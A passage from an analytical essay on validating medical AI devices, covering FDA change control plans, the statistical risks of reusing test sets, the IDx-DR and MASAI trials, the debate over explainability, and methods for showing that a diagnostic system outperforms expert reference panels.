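A manufacturer could already write the fuller comparison into its plan. In an appendix, the FDA asks applicants how they will evaluate performance against "previously validated versions, including the original version", which is broader than the two comparisons in the main text. The FDA does not require more than two comparisons, and it leaves the margin to be settled for each device.

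The original version against which updates are compared can also change. FDA staff have explained that a plan belongs to the version of the device it was authorised with, so a manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan has to establish a new one for the modified device. If the new plan uses that device as its baseline, any performance lost in earlier updates no longer counts. The agency will see a summary of those updates and the device's current performance, and a reviewer might well object to a large decline, but the protection then depends on the reviewer noticing it. Fixed targets like Fibresolve's 30% and 80% are cruder than a comparison, but they stay the same as long as each new plan repeats them.

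### Using the same patients again

Fibresolve's version 2 was tested on 300 patients whose cases had already been used to test version 1. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this is not an independent validation, but argue that reusing a locked set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision. Their argument has merit, because half of these patients waited about seven months or longer between their first assessment and a final diagnosis, and a new set with an equally good reference standard would need surgical tissue from hundreds more patients.

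For version 2 the risk looks small, since the developers trained it on other patients and report a single planned change. It would be larger for version 3, because anyone working on it can now read how the first two versions did on these same 300 people, broken down by age, sex, lung capacity and make of scanner. If the developers concentrate on patients with good lung capacity, where both versions did badly, they may find a real sign of early disease or just a quirk shared by the few such patients in the test set. They could not use this test to determine which they had found. Publishing detailed results is good practice in almost every other respect, but it makes the test set less useful for evaluating later versions.

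In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated how badly a series of approved updates can go wrong. Four of the six authors work at the FDA. The simulation started with a prediction formula that was already the best possible, so any change would make it worse. The formula used six variables that mattered and ignored 94 that didn't. A developer then tried 50 changes, each giving some weight to an irrelevant variable, and tested them all on the same 100 patients. The developer learned only whether each change had passed. After a pass, the developer moved the same variable's weight further in the same direction, and after a failure, tried something else.

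With an ordinary test at the 10% level, at least one harmful change was approved in 75% of the simulations. Performance was measured by the AUC, the probability that the formula gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. This happened even though the developer received only a yes or no after each attempt. The 75% figure is closer to a worst case than to a forecast, because the developer was deliberately trying to fit the test set, and 50 attempts would let some bad changes through even if the test set were not reused.

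Since about 2015, computer scientists have worked on "reusable holdout" sets, which are test sets that stay valid through many rounds. The common idea is to tell the developer less about the results. Dwork and colleagues added random noise to the reported scores, and Blum and Hardt rounded the scores to a coarse grid. Feng, Pennello and colleagues object that such methods are guaranteed to work only on test sets much larger than medicine can usually provide. Their own method reports only pass or fail, and makes the test stricter to account for the information that even this reveals.

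Suppose a developer submits three models for testing, one after another. There is one possible first submission. The second may depend on whether the first passed, so it has two possibilities, and the third may depend on both earlier results, so it has four. The simplest safe correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by all seven possible tests, even though only three take place. For 15 tests there are 32,767 possibilities, and dividing by that number leaves a threshold that few real improvements can meet.

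Two changes make the simple correction for reusing a test set much less strict. First, when a version passes, its share of the permitted error goes to later tests. Second, the developer can write down in advance exactly how it would update the model without seeing any test results, and the procedure then checks how closely the actual updates follow that plan. The closer they are, the less the developer can have fitted the model to the test set, and the milder the correction. In a simulation with 800 test patients and a developer who honestly retrained on new data, the simple correction approved an average of two updates out of a possible 15. The version with a plan approved an average of 5.5, and its final model had an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.75. On real intensive care records the ranking was the same, but the differences were smaller.

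This approach suits change control plans fairly well, because a manufacturer already has to describe its re-training method before the FDA authorises the plan. The description would need to be more exact, including which data the manufacturer would use and when.

The FDA asks how manufacturers will protect test data they reuse, but it doesn't recommend a method, limit how many times a test set may be used, or say which results developers may see. It does want manufacturers to supplement or replace older test data to reflect current patients, which also reduces the problems caused by reuse. New cases can also expose faults peculiar to the updated version that an old test set might miss. Retrained Go programs, for example, passed the old tests but failed new ones.

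### Passing by luck

Using new patients for every test stops developers from fitting the test set, but a useless change can still pass by luck. A test at the 5% level will pass a change that has no effect 5% of the time. If a manufacturer tests 20 such changes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Near-identical versions tested on the same patients tend to pass or fail together, which lowers this figure, so using new patients for each test makes it more likely that at least one useless change passes.

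The same arithmetic has more serious consequences in a non-inferiority test. A change whose true loss equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing, so 20 attempts with such changes give a 64% chance of releasing at least one.

The share of a company's approved updates that are worthless depends on what it submits. Suppose it tests 100 changes, of which ten are real improvements, and the test detects a real improvement 80% of the time. Eight good changes pass, along with four or five of the 90 useless ones, so more than a third of the updates announced to hospitals as improvements do nothing. If the company submits only changes it has good reason to believe in, a much smaller share of its approved updates will be worthless, even with the same test.

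Testing each of 20 changes at a stricter threshold of 0.25% instead of 5% brings the overall chance of a false pass back to about 5%. But the same test would then detect a real improvement only about 37% of the time, down from 80%, and restoring the 80% rate would take roughly twice as many patients.

Feng, Emerson and Simon treat the permitted error as a budget. In their simulations, the expected number of bad approvals in any stretch of 15 rounds could not exceed 0.2. Each test uses part of the budget, and the manufacturer gets that part back once the test is far enough in the past. A second, more generous policy also replenishes the budget when the manufacturer demonstrates a clear improvement over its previous best version. The improvement must be clear because a company could otherwise regain budget by switching back and forth between two equally good versions.

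The FDA relies on its rule against repeating a failed test unless the cause of the failure lies outside the plan. This stops a manufacturer from retesting the same version until it passes, but the manufacturer can get much the same effect by retraining with slightly different settings and submitting the result as a new version. The guidance does not make clear whether a failure rules out only that version or the whole planned change. If it rules out only the version, the manufacturer can keep trying indefinitely. The FDA does ask for the manufacturer's statistical plan and how often it expects to run its tests, so a reviewer could demand an error budget. An inspector could also count the attempts afterwards from the manufacturer's record of failed tests, but by then hospitals may have spent months using a version that passed by chance.

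Even the best of these procedures works only for a limited time. Feng, Emerson and Simon designed their policies for a stable population of patients, and tested them on one that changed so much that the ranking of the versions kept reversing. New versions looked better on recent data and then turned out worse. Under the stricter policy, specificity ended at 63%, compared with 77% for a device that was never updated. They acknowledge that their two policies cannot control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with the automatic policy handling updates in between. A change control plan, as the FDA describes it, does not schedule such reviews. The next full review comes when the manufacturer wants to make a change the plan does not allow.

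## Can a device be validated without explaining its answers?

Every test of an update compares the new version with an earlier one or with targets set for the original, so a series of updates can be no more trustworthy than the evidence for the first device. If the device is opaque, most of that evidence has to come from results. Some ways of collecting results cost far more than others, and the cheap ones leave important questions open.

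### From stored cases to randomised trials

The cheapest study runs the software on stored cases with known answers. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) tested software on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women whose breast cancer was found between two screening appointments. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and two radiologists checked whether it had located the cancer. Such a study can show that the software would have raised a flag, but not that a radiologist would have acted on it. This one also can't measure false alarms, because every woman in it had cancer.

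Results on stored cases also depend on how the cases were found. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares an older and a newer version of one mammography program. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers that surfaced between screenings, the figure was 44.5% for the newer version and 45.0% for the older. A company that tested only on cancers found at screening would report a clear improvement without learning that the program was no better at detecting the cancers screening had not picked up.

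In a reader study, clinicians assess the same cases with and without the device's output, usually some weeks apart so that they forget the first reading. This measures whether the device changes their decisions, which matters for any product that only gives advice. But the participants know that no patient depends on their answer, and disease is usually far more common among the cases than in a clinic. A before-and-after study in real clinics avoids both problems. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of software for diabetic eye disease, describes one in Spain with over 42,000 patients, in which general practitioners' sensitivity rose after they started using the program NaIA-RD. However, in a before-and-after study, anything else that changed at the same time, such as extra training, looks like an effect of the software.

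In a prospective trial, researchers fix the device and the analysis before enrolling new patients. The trial measures how accurate the device is when its intended users operate it, but not whether patients end up better off. Measuring that requires a randomised trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without the device. These trials are slow and expensive, and the result applies to one version of the software used in one way.

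### The IDx-DR trial

LumineticsCore, software that screens people with diabetes without a specialist looking at the photographs of their eyes, was called IDx-DR when the FDA authorised it in April 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the prospective trial behind that decision. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care practices between January and July 2017. The practices' own staff, none of whom had photographed an eye before, took the photographs after four hours of training. If the software rejected the photographs as too poor, the operator tried again, and after three failures widened the patient's pupils with drops.

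For the reference standard, a certified photographer used a different camera to take a second set of photographs, which were stereoscopic and covered more than twice as much of the retina. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has graded images for many major trials, assessed them by majority vote without seeing the software's answers. The centre also read cross-sectional optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans of each retina, which show swelling that may not be visible in a photograph.

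IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial. To keep the company from influencing the results, an outside firm locked the software beforehand and denied IDx access to it until the data were final. Partway through, the researchers began recruiting people with high blood sugar to find enough disease. Of the participants they recruited this way and could analyse, 32% had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 19% of the others.

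Both the software and the reading centre produced a usable result for 819 participants. The centre found more than mild disease in the photographs of 198 participants, and the software detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. Abràmoff and colleagues put specificity at 90.7% after correcting for the extra high-risk recruits. The software flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease.

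The paper reports that the system exceeded its preset targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Both estimates did, but the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so a true sensitivity below 85% remains quite plausible. The statistical test that decided whether the trial had succeeded used lower thresholds, 75% and 77.5%, which the results cleared easily. Someone who reads "superiority endpoint: 85.0%" in the results table could easily think the trial had ruled out a lower sensitivity.

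The figures also leave out 73 people who completed every procedure. The reading centre had no completed grading for 40 of them, and the software rejected the photographs of the other 33. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the software was wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, but the lower end of the interval, 76.7%, was still above the threshold. Ten of the 33 people with rejected photographs had the disease. Such patients lose nothing if a clinic refers them to a specialist, but if it sends them home, the software has in effect missed them too, and sensitivity drops to 173 out of 208, or 83%.

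Black participants made up 28% of the people analysed and 47% of the 73 left out. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, possibly because they compared all nine racial categories at once. Taken alone, a gap this large between two groups would arise by chance about once in a thousand trials, but the evidence is somewhat weaker if the comparison was chosen after seeing the data. The published figures don't show whether the software's rejections or the missing gradings account for the gap.

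Earlier studies had scored ophthalmologists, examining eyes directly, against the same grading scale and found average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. Those doctors saw different patients, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that IDx-DR finds more disease than the average ophthalmologist does in a routine examination. Researchers could discover this only because the reading centre was more accurate than both the software and the ophthalmologists. If they had scored the software against a single ophthalmologist, many of its correct referrals would have counted as false alarms.

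The reading centre is also an imperfect reference. Its readers, working from the photographs, identified only six of the 19 participants whose OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. The software flagged 16 of the 19, perhaps because of other damage in the same eyes. Here OCT provided a better reference, but a device that outperforms every available reference needs a different kind of test.

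The choice of reference standard can matter as much as its quality. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that IDx-DR 2.0, tested on patients in the Netherlands, had a sensitivity of 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another. An almost identical version had scored 97% on stored cases in the laboratory, ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to less experienced photographers and partly to the reference standard. In the laboratory study, experts had graded the same flat photographs that the software analyzed, so disease that the photographs didn't show could not be counted as a miss.

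Nobody followed the participants to see whether referral saved their sight. The case for the device therefore also depends on older research showing that early detection and treatment of diabetic retinopathy prevent blindness. Abràmoff and colleagues note that screening for glaucoma has no comparable support. Accuracy is a reasonable substitute for outcomes when a device finds the same disease, at the same stage, that earlier researchers showed to be worth treating. It is a weaker substitute when the device finds disease that doctors would have missed, because the older research may have included few such patients.

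### The MASAI trial

Software for reading mammograms raises this problem, since a cancer too faint for a radiologist to see might become dangerous or never cause any trouble. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested such software within Sweden's public screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

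Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination, which is standard practice. In the other group, a program called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes that the appointment was the same for women in both groups.

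The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This measure is useful for a device that may outperform experts because the cancers that screening missed show up on their own, so nobody has to decide whether the software read a mammogram correctly. The figures for detection at screening come from an earlier report on the same trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, summarises.

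| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (82 cancers) | 1.76 (93 cancers) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group had 0.88 times as many interval cancers as the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just below the preset non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so the trial rules out a 20% rise in interval cancers but doesn't establish a reduction. A difference at least this large would often occur by chance if the two methods were equally good. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, which is reason enough to adopt a method that is no worse.

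The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers. It rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have harmed the patient. The AI-supported group had about 74 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers, or about 63 more cancers in total. Some of these would presumably have turned up at a later round, and early treatment may have helped those women. Others might never have caused symptoms. The European panel is optimistic because most of the extra tumours were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Successful early detection should find tumours like these, but slow-growing tumours that never needed treatment can look the same.

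Later screening rounds should help separate the two. If the software finds dangerous cancers early, doctors should find fewer advanced ones in the same women a few years later. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that researchers still need to study those rounds and cost-effectiveness. Encouragingly, the AI-supported group already had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 versus 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 versus 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only.

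Even this trial was too small to show that the software did better on the main outcome, the rate of interval cancer. If the true rates are 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No practical trial could be large enough to compare rates of failures much rarer than interval cancer.

The trial also tested a way of using the software as much as the software itself. At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the results don't support letting the software clear women without a human reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that used similar software differently, as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists. Strictly, that arrangement and each new version of the software need their own evidence. MASAI used Transpara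 1.7, and version 2.1 was already available for the comparison of stored mammograms described earlier.

Within those limits, the radiologists and regulators have a solid estimate of what happens when a screening programme adopts this software, and they did not need to know why it gives a particular mammogram a 10.

### The dispute over explanations

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defends validating a device without explaining its answers. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin and other drugs long before anyone understood how they worked. He also points out that medicine's explanations have often been wrong, and that doctors have harmed patients by trusting a plausible theory over a careful test. If a hospital picks a less accurate system because its reasoning is easier to follow, some patients will be harmed as a result.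 London wants regulators to require good evidence that a system works for a specific task and to stop people from using it for others.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar position in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (2021), mainly by examining the available explanations. Most are post hoc, meaning that a second method produces them after the model has answered. For an image, the explanation is usually a heat map that colours the areas that most influenced the answer. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia and the heat map highlights part of the left lung. The model may have responded to the cloudy patch there, to the edge of the heart, or to something no radiologist would consider. The map doesn't show which, and a doctor will tend to assume that the model relied on the same feature the doctor would. Ghassemi and colleagues think such methods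 can help developers look for faults across many cases but offer little assurance about an individual patient.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, agrees that post-hoc explanations are unreliable but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched the model in every case would make the model unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong some of the time, and its users can't tell when. She proposes building models that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a scoring sheet that adds up points. She contends that these models are often as accurate as opaque ones when the variables are meaningful, such as age or blood pressure.

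A pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 is probably the best evidence for her side. It had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals treated those patients as high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept them alive. The researchers found the rule because they could read the model. Testing it on stored cases would not have exposed the rule, because the same pattern held there and the rule made the predictions more accurate.

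A randomised trial would probably have exposed the mistake, but only after patients with asthma had been harmed. The value of inspection therefore depends a good deal on the strength of the other evidence for a device. London's argument is persuasive for a system supported by a trial like MASAI, but if a system has been tested only on stored records, being able to read the model may be the only protection against this sort of mistake.

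Rudin's remedy is harder to apply to images, because a single pixel means nothing. IDx-DR is a partial compromise. It has separate detectors for the recognised signs of retinopathy, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs into a verdict. A specialist could in principle check whether a spot that the software treats as a haemorrhage is one, but not how the detector, usually a neural network, recognised it. Abràmoff and colleagues expected this design to reduce racial bias, because the signs are the same in everyone. They found no significant effect of race on accuracy, but with only 198 diseased participants they could have detected only a large effect. The design also limits a system meant to exceed experts, because detectors built for known signs aren't designed to find one that nobody has described.

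### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

If explanations protect patients, clinicians should reject more of a system's wrong answers when they see its explanations. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points when its answers came with heat maps. The researchers also made deliberately biased models, one of which took old age as a sign of pneumonia. Advice from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. That difference could easily have been due to chance, even though the biased models' heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

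Prinster and colleagues (2024) asked 220 physicians to read chest X-rays with AI advice, which was explained either by highlighting the relevant area of the image or by showing similar past cases. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 93% of the time with highlighting and 85% with past cases. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 24% and 26% of the time. Compared with past cases, highlighting made physicians more likely to accept correct advice, but did not visibly help them reject wrong advice.

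More recent experiments have found that explanations help slightly on average. In a 2025 study by Chanda and colleagues, 76 dermatologists judged images of moles and melanomas. They were 2.8 points more accurate when the system explained its answers in dermatologists' own terms than when it gave only the answers. Nicolson and colleagues (2025) had sonographers estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's prediction cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding an explanation cut it to 14.3, but this further gain could have been due to chance, and some sonographers did worse with the explanation than without it.

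The 2025 results don't overturn the earlier ones, because an average gain can come entirely from clinicians accepting correct advice more readily. All four experiments are reader studies, which are usually artificial, and a better kind of explanation might help more. For now, a regulator has little basis for treating an explanation as a safeguard against a model's errors.

### Explanation as a legal boundary

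US law nevertheless gives explanations considerable weight, through the exemption for advisory software whose basis a professional can independently review. Congress enacted the exemption in December 2016, and independent review is the last of the four criteria that the software must meet. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The current version is dated 29 January and replaced one issued on 6 January. The consultancy Innolitics has transcribed it in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

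The boundary doesn't affect IDx-DR or Transpara, because both analyse medical images. Under the first criterion, software that analyses a medical image or a continuous signal, such as a heart trace, is a device however well it explains its answers. To avoid being classed as a device, software must also meet the second criterion, which requires it to work from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result. The third criterion requires it to support a professional's judgement without replacing it, so software that advises patients is also a device.

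The FDA recommends that developers satisfy the fourth criterion by identifying the software's inputs, describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and giving the professional relevant information about the individual patient, including which data are missing. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the professional has no time to review that information. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion, which it says gets worse under time pressure.

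In one of the agency's examples, which is close to the software at issue here, a program reads a patient's records, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and summarises its performance. The agency still considers it a device, partly because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs or how the development and validation data differed, and the professional can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

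It is less clear what would happen if the developer added a list of influential variables. For an opaque model, that list would be the kind of post-hoc explanation that both Rudin and Ghassemi distrust. The guidance accepts "AI/ML techniques" as a description of a program's general approach, so it doesn't exclude machine learning outright. But it also calls for professionals to understand how the logic applied to their patient, and nobody can show that for a large neural network. The law firm Covington observes that the guidance never directly addresses how AI products could meet the criteria, although the FDA had presented it as focused on AI.

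Covington considers the January revision modest overall. The main relaxation is for software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 guidance treated such software as a device, which in effect pushed developers to offer a list of options even when only one made sense. The FDA still reads the law that way, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it hasn't defined, and the software meets the other criteria.

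Under this boundary, software can avoid the FDA's review of test results if the basis for its answers is readable. That is sensible for a program that matches a patient to a published guideline, because a doctor can look up the guideline and check the match. It is much riskier for a statistical model with an explanation attached, because explanations have seldom helped clinicians notice mistakes when this was tested in experiments. A developer could avoid review by adding an explanation, leaving patients with an unreadable model whose test results the FDA had not examined.

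### Audits of authorised devices

Regulated software has often had less testing than IDx-DR. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. For 226 of them (43%), they found no published clinical validation. Another 144 had been validated on past cases, and 148 had been validated prospectively, 22 of them in randomised trials. Lunde's later search for registered prospective trials had bleaker results, probably in part because many prospective studies are never registered.

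The public summaries for the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 are thin too. Almarie and colleagues found that only 49 of them (29%) gave both sensitivity and specificity. Some of the others may have had good reason to leave these out, since a program that outlines an organ or sharpens a scan doesn't make a yes-or-no diagnosis. That wouldn't justify leaving out who the patients were, yet only 26 summaries (15.5%) gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. For most devices, then, an outsider couldn't look for a gap like the one among IDx-DR's excluded participants. Reporting of race and ethnicity has still improved since an earlier review of 692 devices, which Almarie and colleagues cite. That review found such data for 3.6% of devices, and links to peer-reviewed studies of performance for fewer than 2%.

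A product with no published tests may still have been tested, because its manufacturer may have given the FDA results that neither of them published. But a hospital choosing between two products can't see those results, and it can't inspect the models either.

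## How is a system tested once it is better than the experts?

The IDx-DR trial could check its results against a reading centre that was more accurate than both the software and ophthalmologists, but few tasks have such a standard. Several recent papers report AI systems that diagnose better than physicians, so it matters how each study determined the correct diagnoses.

### AI systems against physicians

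Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. o1 is a large language model, software that learns to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. The model and two physicians read the same text from each patient's record, as it stood at three stages of the visit, and listed up to five possible diagnoses. The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

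| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model was right for 51 patients, and the two physicians were right for 42 and 38. The differences were significant at the first two stages but not at admission.

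*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same study, describes how the lists were scored. Two other physicians on the research team read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. They then graded the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written each one, and could rarely guess. Before discussing their grades, they agreed on only 54% of the lists.

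The graders had no more training than the physicians they were grading, but they knew how each case had turned out. Grading against known outcomes is a sensible way to judge a system that may be better than its judges. It fails when the hospital never found the right diagnosis, because a model that named it would lose marks.

The comparison was fair in that both sides had the same information, but the headline of KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) is misleading. The two physicians were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency doctors, and they worked only from text written by other clinicians, without seeing or hearing the patients as doctors normally do. By the admission stage, that text included the admitting doctor's assessment. All the patients were ill enough to be admitted, so the results don't show whether the model would have caught illnesses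 in people whom doctors wrongly sent home. Brodeur and colleagues themselves point out that emergency decisions often depend less on naming the disease than on deciding whom to treat first and where to send them.

Their other experiments used written cases and compared the model mostly with physicians' scores from earlier studies. On five cases about treatment, the model's median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians with conventional resources. On six diagnostic cases it scored 97% against 74%, a difference that could have been due to chance. It was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. The preprint called the model's performance "superhuman", but the journal version dropped the word. The emergency results support a narrower claim, that o1 did better than two particular physicians at one task done on paper. In Burden's terms, this is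 some evidence that o1 beats the average expert, but it doesn't show that o1 beats the best one.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO had a much bigger lead. According to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system has an AI model simulate a panel of doctors who decide together what to ask the patient and which tests to order. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) gives the scores from a paper published in *Science* that October. On 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83.2% of the time and generalist physicians 36.1%. On 325 cases based on emergency visits, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

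These physicians could consult textbooks and the internet. An earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), reported 80% for the system and an average of 20% for physicians, who had no reference works. The physicians' score nearly doubled in the later study while the system's hardly changed, though the studies may differ in other ways too. A large gap remains, but the journal chooses its cases because they are unusual and confusing, and a generalist who met one in practice would call a specialist. The gap is smaller on the emergency cases, which are closer to ordinary work. Both tests were simulations, and Microsoft's researchers next plan to test the system on triage in the emergency waiting rooms of the same Boston hospital.

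A language model may also have read published cases during training. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this on 143 cases from the same journal. An early version of o1 listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of later ones. They found no significant difference, but judging by the percentages, only 34 of the cases were later ones, too few to rule out a drop of 20 points. The model could not have memorised the Boston emergency records, so those 76 patients are better evidence than the larger sets of published cases.

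Two papers in *Nature* used simulated patients, according to Zhao's *AI Can Match or Even Surpass Doctors in Diagnosis and Treatment Decisions*, a Chinese news report based on the *Financial Times*. MIRA, built by researchers in Dresden and Heidelberg, correctly diagnosed 87.1% of more than 500 emergency cases, compared with 78.1% for a group of six physicians. The cases covered only eight conditions, and software played the patients. The developers admit that the software may have given a more orderly account than a frightened person would. Google's AMIE advised actors playing patients over several visits in 100 scenarios, and its plans followed British clinical guidelines more closely than those of 21 general practitioners.

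A guideline is an awkward standard for judging a system that might be better than the people who wrote it. A doctor who departs from the guideline for a good reason loses marks, and so does a system that has found a better treatment. Julie Jacko, a health informatics professor at Edinburgh who was not involved in the work, told the *Financial Times* that the AI's advice was mostly more precise and complete than the doctors', but differed little in clinical correctness.

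### Scoring against a panel that makes mistakes

Suppose a panel of specialists correctly judges 90% of a set of yes-or-no cases, and a tester uses the panel's verdicts as the reference standard.

| System | True accuracy | Score against the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| Very good, with errors unrelated to the panel's | 95% | 86% |
| Copies the panel, mistakes included | 90% | 100% |

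The perfect system loses a mark each time the panel is wrong, so it scores 90%. The very good system and the panel are both right in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases and both wrong in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. With only two possible answers, they also agree when both are wrong, so the system scores 86%. The copy scores 100%. A pass mark of 95% would therefore pass only the copy, which is the least accurate of the three.

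A tester can't judge even roughly how good a system is from a score of 86%. The system and the panel disagree on 14% of cases, and the panel is wrong on 10%. If all the panel's mistakes fall among the disagreements, the system is right 96% of the time. If none do, the system repeats them all and is right only 76% of the time. The tester would also have to know how far the two sets of mistakes overlap, which can't be worked out from the score.

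The distortion is worse for rare diseases. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease. The panel finds 90 of them and wrongly diagnoses 1% of the healthy people, or 99, so it is right about almost 99% of the group. A perfect device flags the 100 who are ill, but the panel counts 189 people as ill and the device flags only 90 of those, so its measured sensitivity is 48%.

A panel of specialists can correct one member's mistake, but not a mistake they all make. If three specialists are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority verdict is right 97.2% of the time. But specialists often learned from the same textbooks and are looking at the same image. If the image doesn't show the disease, or all three were taught to ignore a faint sign of it, adding a fourth specialist won't help.

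### Showing superiority without the right answers

When experts disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. Frequent disagreement therefore puts a ceiling on their accuracy, which a tester can calculate without knowing the right answers. Qiongkai Xu, Christian Walder and Chenchen Xu use this idea in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*. They calculate a ceiling for the accuracy of the average annotator (a person who labels examples) and a floor for the model's. If the floor is higher than the ceiling, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

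The ceiling has a short proof. Suppose a share s of annotators label an item, such as an image, correctly. If we draw two annotators at random, with replacement, the chance that both are right is s². Two annotators who are both right must agree, so the chance that any two drawn this way agree is at least s².

Now average over all the items. The mean agreement is at least the mean of s². The mean of a set of squares is never less than the square of their mean, so the mean agreement is also at least the square of the mean of s. The mean of s is the average annotator's accuracy. It follows that

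average annotator's accuracy ≤ √(mean agreement between pairs).

Because the name goes back before the second draw, the same annotator can be drawn twice and will always agree with themselves. The mean has to include these self-pairs, which make up five of the 25 possible draws when there are five annotators. Xu, Walder and Xu prove the same bound by comparing annotators two at a time. Unlike the argument above, their proof assumes that when one annotator is right, the others are no less likely to be right.

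The floor for the model does need one. The tester pools the annotators' labels, for instance by majority vote, and counts how often the model agrees with the result. Where the pooled label is right, the model agrees with it exactly when the model is right too. Where the pooled label is wrong, the model can agree only by making the same mistake. Assume that on those items, the model gives the right answer at least as often as it repeats the mistake. Then

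agreement = (both right) + (same mistake)
≤ (both right) + (model right, pooled label wrong) = model's accuracy.

The model's accuracy is therefore at least its agreement with the pooled label. (The paper states the assumption separately for each wrong answer. With three or more possible answers, that is slightly too weak for the proof, which needs the version given here.)

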